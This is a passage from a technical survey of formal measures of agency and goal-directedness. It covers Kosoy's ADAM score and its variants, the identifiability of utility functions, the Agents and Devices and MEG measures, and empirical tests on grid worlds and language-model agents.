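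The first term is the length of the simplest policy that does as well as π, as in the 2020 definition. It is large only if no simple policy does as well. The second term, K(U, M), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the goal and the machine, and it penalises contrived explanations. If the goal takes 400 bits and the machine 500, but both contain the same 200-bit description of a lock, K(U, M) is about 700.

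Under the 2020 definition, the red-light prior gave a list of 2,046 coin tosses a score of nearly 2,000. This penalty prevents that, because a machine with this prior has to contain the list, so K(U, M) is at least about 2,000 bits and the score falls to about zero. Splitting the list in half between the goal and the prior doesn't raise the score, because the joint length counts both halves.

Because ADAM counts every bit of the prior, it can also give a negative score where the 2022 measure gave a positive one. The agent that knew the combination of a safe had a net score of 7.9 bits under the 2022 measure, but the observer in that example already knew the environment. Under ADAM, an observer who says that the agent expects this combination has to include its 20 bits in the prior. The simplest policy that opens the safe takes about 20 bits, while the goal and the prior take 12 + 20 = 32,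 so this explanation scores about 20 − 32 = −12.

If expected utilities under ζ_M were computable, short search programs would keep every agent's score below a constant. ADAM avoids this limit only because Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, so no program can carry out the search exactly.

### Four properties

AIXI has an infinite score, provided its goal is hard enough that no computable policy does as well on it.

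A computable policy π scores at most about K(π), for the same reason as in the 2020 definition. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

There are also computable policies with arbitrarily high scores, for which nearly all the bits contribute. One example uses a simple goal and prior that no computable policy maximises exactly. Let π be the simplest policy that does better than every policy with a program of up to 10,000 bits. Any policy that does as well as π must beat all those policies too, so it can't be simpler than π. The first term is therefore exactly K(π), and the score is K(π) minus the length of the goal and prior.

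Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant, because it changes each of the two terms by at most a constant. The priors don't add to this change, because the supremum is over all machines M, whichever one measures the lengths.

### The version with random policies

ADAM doesn't use random policies, but Kosoy listed two variants that do. Both draw the policies from a Solomonoff prior, the simplicity baseline from the earlier sections.

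| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| ADAM | sup over (U, M) of [ length of the simplest policy that does as well − K(U, M) ] |
| Random-policy variant | sup over (U, M) of [ −log₂(tail mass) − K(U, M) ] |
| Averaged variant | log₂ of the average of 1/(tail mass), over pairs (U, M) drawn from a simplicity prior |

The random-policy variant is the net score of 2022 with the prior added to the search. The averaged variant adds up the evidence for all explanations instead of picking the best one. If 1,024 pairs each have a net score of 20 bits and the rest contribute almost nothing, the random-policy variant gives 20 bits and the averaged variant gives about 30. The sum inside the averaged variant's logarithm is the same kind of sum that normalises the posterior over goals.

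Up to a constant, the random-policy variant is never larger than either of the others. The simplest policy π′ that does as well contributes at least about 2^−K(π′) to the tail mass, so minus the logarithm of the tail mass is at most about K(π′). The average includes the best pair's share, so it can't be much lower than that share. It is an open problem whether the three versions are equal up to a constant.

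Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM because she can prove more about it. For the variants, she knows that computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, but she doesn't know whether the scores can come close to K(π). The argument for ADAM uses the simplest policy above a certain level of performance, so no simpler policy does as well. Any number of more complicated policies could still do as well, and their combined weight would lower the random-policy score but not ADAM.

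This difference could in principle be large. Suppose an agent prints 1,000 bits, and its goal is a string that no program shorter than 900 bits can produce. There are 2^1,000 strings and fewer than 2^900 such programs, so almost every string succeeds. The simplest successful policy takes about 900 bits. But a random program will almost certainly succeed if it begins with an instruction to print the 1,000 bits that follow. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the tail mass is about 2^−30. With a 50-bit goal, the simplest-policy comparison gives 850 bits and the random-policy comparison gives −20.

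ADAM doesn't allow the goal of producing a string with no short description, because no program can check that a string has none. If the describing programs have a time limit, the check becomes possible, but then a short program can search for a string that passes and print it. So a large gap would have to come from the prior, which is uncomputable even though the time-limited goal is computable.

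The gap matters for Kosoy's conjecture that chance rarely produces agents, which she restated for ADAM. If a computable procedure turns coin tosses into policies, the average ADAM of those policies should be at most about the procedure's description length. The incompressible-string goal shows how this could fail, because printing coin tosses is a very simple procedure, yet nearly everything it printed would score about 850 bits under that goal. The random-policy variant avoids this problem because the bound on lucky scores holds for pairs of goals and priors as well as for goals alone. At least in finite games, proving that the versions agree up to a constant would therefore also prove the conjecture.

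### Optimisers with short programs

A commenter objected that some very capable agents would get a low score, because an explicit optimiser has a short program. Take a goal U and a program that approximates AIXI for U with a limited amount of computation, which a parameter n controls. The description length of this policy is about

C + K(U) + K(n),

where C is the length of the general optimisation routine. A huge n can have a very short description. The commenter used the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4, 4) is already 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3. With n = A(k, k), the parameter takes only about log₂ k bits to describe.

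The policy's score for its own goal is then at most about C + log₂ k, since its length is C + K(U) + log₂ k and the penalty removes K(U). A different goal V might explain the policy better, so the commenter considered two cases:

- If V is at most C bits shorter than U, the penalty removes nearly as much, and the score is at most 2C + log₂ k.
- If V is shorter than that, an optimiser built for V with the same computing budget should do at least as well on V as the optimiser for U does. That optimiser takes C + K(V) + log₂ k bits, so the score is at most C + log₂ k.

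If C is 1,000 bits and k is 1,024, the score is at most 2,010 bits, and the computing budget is far larger than any physical system could supply. AIXI, which this policy closely imitates, has an infinite score.

The commenter described the argument as heuristic. Its weak step is the assumption made in the case of the shorter goal, because that assumption could fail for unusual goals. The optimiser could also lose to a short program that runs for more than A(k, k) steps before stopping. But if the measure worked only because of such programs, it would not really measure what Kosoy intended.

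The argument also applies to people. For any goal and prior that might explain a person, an optimiser with an enormous budget presumably does at least as well as the person. Describing that optimiser takes only about C + log₂ k more bits than describing the goal and prior together. A person's ADAM would then be no more than a constant, and the measure could not reliably distinguish a person from a table.

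A high score would come from information that no short program can compute. In another of her open problems, for example, Kosoy asked how high ADAM can be for a policy that a machine with n internal states can carry out. Such a machine's transition table takes on the order of n · log n bits (about 22,000 bits for 1,000 states with two observations and two actions), which limits the score. She asked whether scores proportional to n occur for infinitely many n. A reader suggested that a short program could try all machines up to a given size and imitate the best, which would keep the scores very low. Kosoy replied that no program can measure how well each machine does, because this involves the Solomonoff prior. A program can approximate the result if it is given some bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program eventually halts, but those bits add to the description length.

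The first n bits of Chaitin's constant are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt, and no program much shorter than n bits can produce them. A policy that stored these bits could plausibly beat every short optimiser, and they would be the bits that count towards its agency. Nothing suggests that people or animals store anything like them.

Kosoy agreed that the objection is important and said she was well aware of it. She expects ADAM without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that also penalises computation, such as the C of her 2020 definition. The optimiser with budget A(k, k) would then have enormous complexity, because the logarithm of its running time is enormous, and it would no longer cap the score of agents with ordinary budgets.

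Kosoy thinks it would be even better for the measure to use a "frugal" universal prior, which would keep the preference for simple hypotheses but allow efficient computation. No such prior exists yet. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she reported preliminary results on the formal languages she hopes to build one from and said the problem was still very much open.

### Inferring the goal when the prior is known

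ADAM produces a number, but Kosoy's alignment protocol needs the goal itself. Behaviour alone can't fully separate an agent's goal from its prior. Suppose one of two lamps, left or right, lights up once, and an agent presses the button on the lit side. The agent may expect the left lamp with probability 3/4 and value a match on the left at 1/3 and a match on the right at 1. Or it may expect each lamp with probability 1/2 and value any match at 1/2. In both cases a match on either side adds 1/4 to expected utility, so each policy has the same expected utility in both cases. Only the product of probability and utility affects behaviour, so Kosoy suggests that an observer inferring both should try to recover just this product.

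To simplify the problem, she first fixes the prior to the Solomonoff prior of the reference machine M₀. The measure becomes

ADAM₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

with expected utilities under that prior. The candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions that reach the supremum or come close to it.

The history-indicator utility typically fails this test. A computable utility function can depend only slightly on the distant future, because a program must be able to estimate it to any given accuracy from a finite part of the history. With an infinite horizon, the indicator therefore has to be graded, for example by assigning 1 − 2^−k to a history that first departs from π after k steps. Its description length is still about K(π), so its score is again at most about zero. If the agent has a high ADAM₀, this score is far below the supremum.

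If ADAM₀ is low, however, many goals lie within a few bits of each other, and the choice of machine determines which one is inferred. Kosoy accepts this for things like rocks, to which nobody can ascribe a canonical utility function. She hopes the inferred goal becomes stable as the score grows. Fixing the prior makes ADAM less independent of the machine, but ADAM₀ still changes by at most a constant if the prior stays the same and only the machine that measures description lengths changes.

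The method also assumes that there is one goal to find. People may consist of several agents with different aims, or have preferences that change over time. Kosoy answers that the framework may need extending for such cases, but the agents within a person might also cooperate so well that they act as one. She would rather understand the simple model first and extend it once it has clearly failed.

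### The uniqueness conjecture

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. Kosoy hoped that the remaining ambiguity would be harmless for highly agentic policies.

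She concentrated on policies with an infinite ADAM₀, and also assumed that the policy is AIXI for some computable goal, which doesn't seem to follow from the infinite score. The length penalty doesn't help to identify the goal in this case, because every computable goal on which no computable policy does as well as π gets an infinite score, however long its description is. The goal therefore has to be narrowed down using the policy itself.

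Two utility functions are locally equivalent if every infinite history has a neighbourhood in which U₁ = α · U₂ + β, for some positive α and some β that may differ between neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood of a history includes all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. So after enough steps, the two functions differ only by scale and a constant, whatever has happened so far. Kosoy chose this weak form of agreement because a limited number of small changes in reward may not affect which policy is best.

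Her conjecture was that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the two are locally equivalent.

A commenter first asked whether squaring a utility function would refute this, since it keeps the same best histories. It doesn't, because squaring changes expected values and so can change the best policy. The commenter then suggested changing the function somewhere far from what the optimal policy does. For example, a program that plays Go might value some strange losing position at −1.01 instead of −1 and still play the same moves.

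Kosoy agreed at once that this makes the conjecture false as stated. Setting the utility to 0 on all histories that contain an action the optimal policy never takes leaves that policy's expected utility unchanged and makes no alternative better, so the policy is still optimal. But after that action the new utility function is constant while the original may vary, and no positive α can turn one into the other. In the lamp game, the new function is the match count with the score set to zero whenever the first press is wrong. The copying policy maximises both this function and the original match count.

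An infinite score doesn't rule out the altered goal. The change never raises a policy's expected utility, so any policy that does as well as π on the altered goal also does as well as π on the original. If no computable policy can do as well as π on the original goal, none can on the altered goal, and both scores are infinite.

Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations. Under a Solomonoff prior, every finite sequence of observations is possible whatever the agent does, so there is no unreachable place in which to hide a change.
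- Use only instrumental rewards, which depend on how the agent's future observations would respond to its actions.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can reach.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. Kosoy didn't see how to extend this condition to agents with a finite score.

Another commenter criticized the version in which utility depends only on observations. Suppose the agent sees a green or a red light at each step, and k is the number of green lights before the first red one. Let U₁ be 1 − 2^−k and U₂ be 1 − 3^−k. Both goals give higher utility the later the first red light appears. Now choose a universal machine whose prior gives weight 3/4 to an environment that starts with green and then shows green if the agent presses one button and red if it presses the other.

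After n green lights, pressing the green button leaves U₁ short of 1 by an average of at most (3/4) · 2^−(n+1) + (1/4) · 2^−n = (5/8) · 2^−n. Pressing the other button leaves it short by an average of at least (6/8) · 2^−n. For U₂, the bounds are (1/2) · 3^−n and (3/4) · 3^−n. Always pressing the green button is therefore optimal for both goals.

The goals are not locally equivalent. Near the history in which every light is green, U₁ falls short of 1 by 2^−k and U₂ by 3^−k. The ratio between these shortfalls is (3/2)^k, which grows without limit, so no single α fits. The difference could matter to an AI that acts on the inferred goal. Suppose it must choose between exactly two green lights for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of green lights forever and a 40% chance of only one. The gamble is better under U₁ (0.80 against 0.75), but the certain option is better under U₂ (about 0.89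 against 0.87).

This example doesn't cover the case Kosoy cared about most, policies with an infinite score. Always pressing one button takes a very short program, so its ADAM₀ is at most a constant. The commenter suspected that the problem persists for infinite scores, but found it hard to construct an example with an uncomputable policy. A version of the conjecture that combines an infinite score with utilities that depend only on observations may therefore still be true, but it is unproved. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that the conjecture as stated is false and that other versions might be true.

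Restricting the comparison to reachable histories would be the most direct way to rule out the altered goal. Kosoy doubted that this is enough for an AI meant to pursue a person's goals better than the person does. Such an AI has to act differently from the person, and its actions may lead to histories that the person's policy would never reach. A goal recovered only on reachable histories gives the AI no guidance in those cases.

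## Measures that ask how well a goal predicts behaviour (2018 to 2026)

Kosoy's scores depend on what a policy achieves. Other measures score a goal by how well it predicts the policy's actions. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat something as having goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a planner that pursues it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list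 of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

Each explanation starts with probability 1/2. Within each, a device or goal with a description of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, as in the simplicity prior. Agents may make mistakes. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal, and otherwise it takes some other action. The observer doesn't know ε, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are two actions and one of them is best each time, the probability of a particular sequence of T actions, T₊ of them best, is

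1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T₊)),

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose which T₊ actions are the best ones. Ten presses that all match the lamp have probability 1/11 under the goal of matching, and ten presses with one mistake have probability 1/110.

Every action of π is the best one for π's history-indicator utility, so no goal predicts the behaviour better. Only the prior can favour another goal over it. In the 20-move walk to the corner, the regular path has two good moves at each of the first ten steps and one at each of the last ten. The corner goal takes 12 bits to describe and another 14.4 to predict the path, for a total of 26.4. The indicator takes 14 bits and another 4.4, for a total of 18.4, which is 8 bits fewer. As with the random-policy score, the intended goal scores better only if its shorter description saves more bits than its worse predictions add.

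The device hypothesis has a similar problem. If only length counts, a device can contain a general planner plus a goal, so no behaviour favours the agent explanation by more than the length of the planner. This planner is the short search program that limited Kosoy's scores, and Orseau and colleagues suggested the same remedy, a prior that penalises devices for running time. But the prior doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so any device can pass as an agent whose goal is to act like that device. To compensate, they proposed lowering the weight of a goal of length ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The penalty for a goal that copies a device is then about twice the device's length, so the device explanation is favoured unless its running time adds more bits than its length does. This change also doubles the length penalty on real goals.

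The experiments used a grid with four coloured balloons. The only candidate goals were reaching each balloon, so the indicator was not considered as a goal. Each device chose its move based on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. The table gives minus the logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the moves, converted to bits, so lower is better.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
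|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The detour still favours the agent explanation by about 98,000 to one. For the random moves, both explanations do worse than giving each move a probability of 1/4, which takes 200 bits. Another path heads for one balloon and then turns to a second. The agent explanation takes 132.9 bits for this path if the goal is fixed, compared with 93.0 for the device explanation, but only 43.7 if the goal can change.

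### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the device hypothesis and replaced the model of mistakes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a policy's choices. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero when the choice is certain.

For a known goal U, the calculation has three steps. First, for every expected utility that some policy can reach, take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other respects. Second, find which of these policies best predicts the observed one. Third, subtract how well a uniform guess would have predicted it:

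MEG_U(π) = max over p of E_π [ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/N) ) ].

p ranges over the policies from the first step, N is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. In environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β · value), where the value accounts for later random choices and β sets how strongly the policy favours good actions. The policy is uniform when β = 0 and optimal when β is very large.

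Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Recording the mouse's choice takes 0.72 bits on average using this policy's predictions and 1 bit using a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit.

Under a constant utility, the uniform policy is the only candidate, so MEG is zero for every policy. In a forum discussion, a reader objected that the maximum score depends on the optimal policy being unique. One of the measure's creators replied that it should, since following one of many optimal policies is more likely to be an accident, and the constant utility is the extreme case. The reader also found an error in the proof that MEG is never negative and is zero for a uniformly random policy. The creator agreed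 and supplied a new proof, based on the uniform policy always being a candidate. Choosing it gives exactly zero, so the maximum can't be lower.

### How close the two measures are

For a known goal, MEG and g both depend on the policy only through its expected utility. Under the formula for p, the logarithm of an action's probability is β times its value, minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we add these logarithms over all the decisions and average over what π does, the later terms cancel, leaving β times π's expected utility minus a number that doesn't depend on π. The best β makes p's expected utility equal to π's. MEG is therefore how far a policy's entropy must fall below the uniform policy's for it to do as well as π. MEG rises with performance above the uniform policy's expected utility, as its creator recalled in the forum discussion. g never falls as performance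 rises, so the two measures never rank two better-than-random policies in opposite orders on the same goal.

MEG and g can also be close in size. In the quiz with a random answer key, a list that is 60% right has a MEG of 2.9 bits for 100 questions, 29 for 1,000 and 290 for 10,000. The corresponding values of g, with a uniform baseline, are about 5, 33 and 296. In games without observations, MEG is never larger than g. This follows from the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that a random total is far above its average.

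A related formula is common in inverse reinforcement learning. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) writes the probability of a goal, given an observed course of action, as proportional to the goal's prior times e^(reward − log Z). Z depends on the rewards of all possible courses of action, so a goal becomes more probable if the observed course of action collected more reward than is typical. Z has much the same function as the tail mass and is also hard to compute, so the paper trains a model to estimate the goal's probability directly.

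If the agent makes observations, MEG and g differ widely. In the ten-round lamp game, the copying policy has a MEG of 10 bits, one for each press it makes in a single game. Its g is 2,046 bits, one for each history at which it might have to press. The table shows the two-round game.

| Policy | MEG, match count | MEG, own indicator | g, match count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Slip | 0.9 | 2 | 3.7 |
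| Always left | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Always the unlit side | 2 | 2 | 0 |

### Good but unpredictable, predictable but bad

Suppose a driver can take three routes to work, lasting 30, 30.1 and 90 minutes. Over 100 days, the driver takes each of the two fast routes 50 times, in an unpredictable order, and saves nearly as much time as possible. With a uniform baseline, g is about 59 bits, because very few random lists of routes avoid the slow one every day. MEG is also about 59 bits, because the best-predicting policy chooses almost evenly between the fast routes. The model of mistakes in *Agents and Devices* predicts the driver's choices only 5.5 bits better than a uniform guess, because it treats the 30.1-minute route as a mistake no better than the 90-minute one. Unpredictable choices lower this score only because the model doesn't account for how much time each mistake wastes.

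The policy that always presses the unlit side is as predictable as the copying policy but has the worst possible match count. Over ten rounds it gets the maximum MEG, 10 bits, but a g of zero. The formula from *Agents and Devices* gives its ten presses a probability of 1/11, the same as for ten correct presses, because the average over ε includes agents that always avoid the best action.

MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because a policy that reliably minimises a utility function is unlikely to do so by accident. They add that one could give worse-than-random policies a negative score. The forum reader wanted both a superintelligence that shares human values and one with those values reversed to score highly when measured against human values. This makes sense for detecting strong influence over an outcome, but it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem when the aim is to ascribe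 a goal, because the match count and its negative explain every policy equally well.

### Restricting the class of goals

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the maximum over a chosen class of utility functions. For a deterministic policy π, the history-indicator utility always reaches the upper limit, because only π's own actions satisfy it fully and the best-predicting policy is therefore π itself. MEG does not correct for this advantage. In the walk to the corner, the indicator scores 40 bits and the corner goal 22.5, the same values that g gives under a uniform baseline.

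MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the agent's actions out of the class of utility functions. The observer picks some target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers all utility functions of those variables. They note that every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell the observer little. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

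Whether the restriction works depends on how much of the policy's behaviour can be worked out from the target variables. Suppose a counter in the lamp game shows the total number of matches at the end. If the counter is the only target, the class includes the match count but not the indicator. The always-left policy then scores zero for every function in the class, because its totals have exactly the same distribution as those of random presses. But if the targets are the lamps and a green light after each correct press, every press can be worked out from them, so the indicator can be written as a function of the targets and is in the class again. The same happens in the walk if the targets include the walker's position after each move instead of just the final one.

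The restriction therefore only partly replaces K(U). It can exclude the indicator completely, which a length penalty never does, but the observer has to know roughly what the agent might care about. Within the class, MEG penalises a contrived goal no more than a simple one, and it doesn't correct for the number of goals tried. Subtracting K(U) from MEG would add that correction, but the regular path's indicator would keep the advantage it has under a uniform baseline, because MEG compares a policy with uniformly random actions. The simplicity baseline removes that advantage, and MEG has no equivalent of it.

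### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square above where its move would have taken it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They measured MEG for this known reward and for a class of utility functions that depend on the agent's position, searching that class by training a small neural network.

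One experiment made the policy more random by replacing a growing share, ε, of its actions with random ones. When ε was 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the best function the network found. At 0.3 the figures were 0.95 and 11.0, at 0.5 they were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.7 both were 0.1 or less. (MEG is in natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits.) MEG falls as behaviour becomes more random, as it should. But the gap between the two figures is a problem for inferring the goal, because the policy was built to pursue the known reward, with some random actions mixed in, and another utility function predicts it far better. A likely reason is that the true reward heavily penalises random moves beside a cliff, which makes the policy look much less competent than it is.

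The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known reward | MEG, best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success on an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The known-reward figures mostly fit this, although the last one rises again. The other column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better. The walk to the corner showed the same preference for narrow goals. With four squares, the narrower function scores 16.5 units (about 24 bits) higher, so a penalty on description length would reverse the result only if the narrower function needed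 more than 24 extra bits to describe.

With one square, the best function found scores lower than the known reward. A network of that size can presumably represent the known reward, so the search must have missed the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound when used with a neural network.

### Can behaviour settle the question?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the examples of a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese, and a mouse that a black hole swallows whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as any other, and they object that all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. Both MEG and g are zero in these cases, which is reasonable if they measure evidence of goal-directedness, since nothing the mouse does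 there could show what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. Under Kosoy's net score, a condition improves the goal's score only if it adds more to g than to K(U). If the mouse could never meet a second piece of cheese, "this particular piece" rules out no policies and only makes the goal longer. But when a condition adds about as much to g as to K(U), whether it improves the score depends on the choice of universal machine.

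They also consider two mice that react to each other. How well one mouse's policy does then depends on the other's policy and on whether they share the cheese or compete for it. With a score that takes the environment as given, such as the 2022 version, the observer must specify both before scoring either mouse.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, based on the fact that a reward of zero fits all behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be read as having the goal of setting it to 20°. Preferring simple goals or assuming maximum entropy can rule out such readings, but the observer has to supply those principles. The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to later work.

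The objection applies to Kosoy's score, where the observer chooses the universal machine, the baseline and any penalty for computing time. The choice of machine changes the score by at most a constant, but the effect of the baseline can grow with the length of the observation, as it did in the walk of 200 moves.

### What has been tested

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square and compared its moves with optimal ones. Accuracy fell as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. They point out that such failures may show limited ability rather than a missing goal.

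Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The instructions gave the model one goal, but "reach the goal square, and pick up keys" may predict its moves better. As with the quiz-taker who overlooks the word "not", we can't tell from a behavioural score whether this is a mistake or part of what the model pursues. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a model's internal representations as well. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of that too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned.

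*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) contains the experiment closest to Kosoy's comparison with random policies. It tests models on block-building tasks. It first measures a model's abilities that are needed for a task, then places the model's performance on a scale where 0 is what uniformly random actions achieve and 1 is what the model could achieve by using those abilities fully. This separates failing to use an ability from lacking it, but it doesn't measure how rare the performance is among random policies. On a similar scale from chance to a perfect score, getting 60% right in the quiz would score 0.2 however many questions there were, whereas g grows with the number of questions.

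Searches of the work on measuring goal-directedness found no experiment that computes the random-policy score. A small grid such as CliffWorld would be a natural place to start. Its 40 squares and four moves allow 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on position, which is too many to list. Sampling in stages might still estimate the tail mass, and the length of each goal in a fixed programming language could stand in for K(U).
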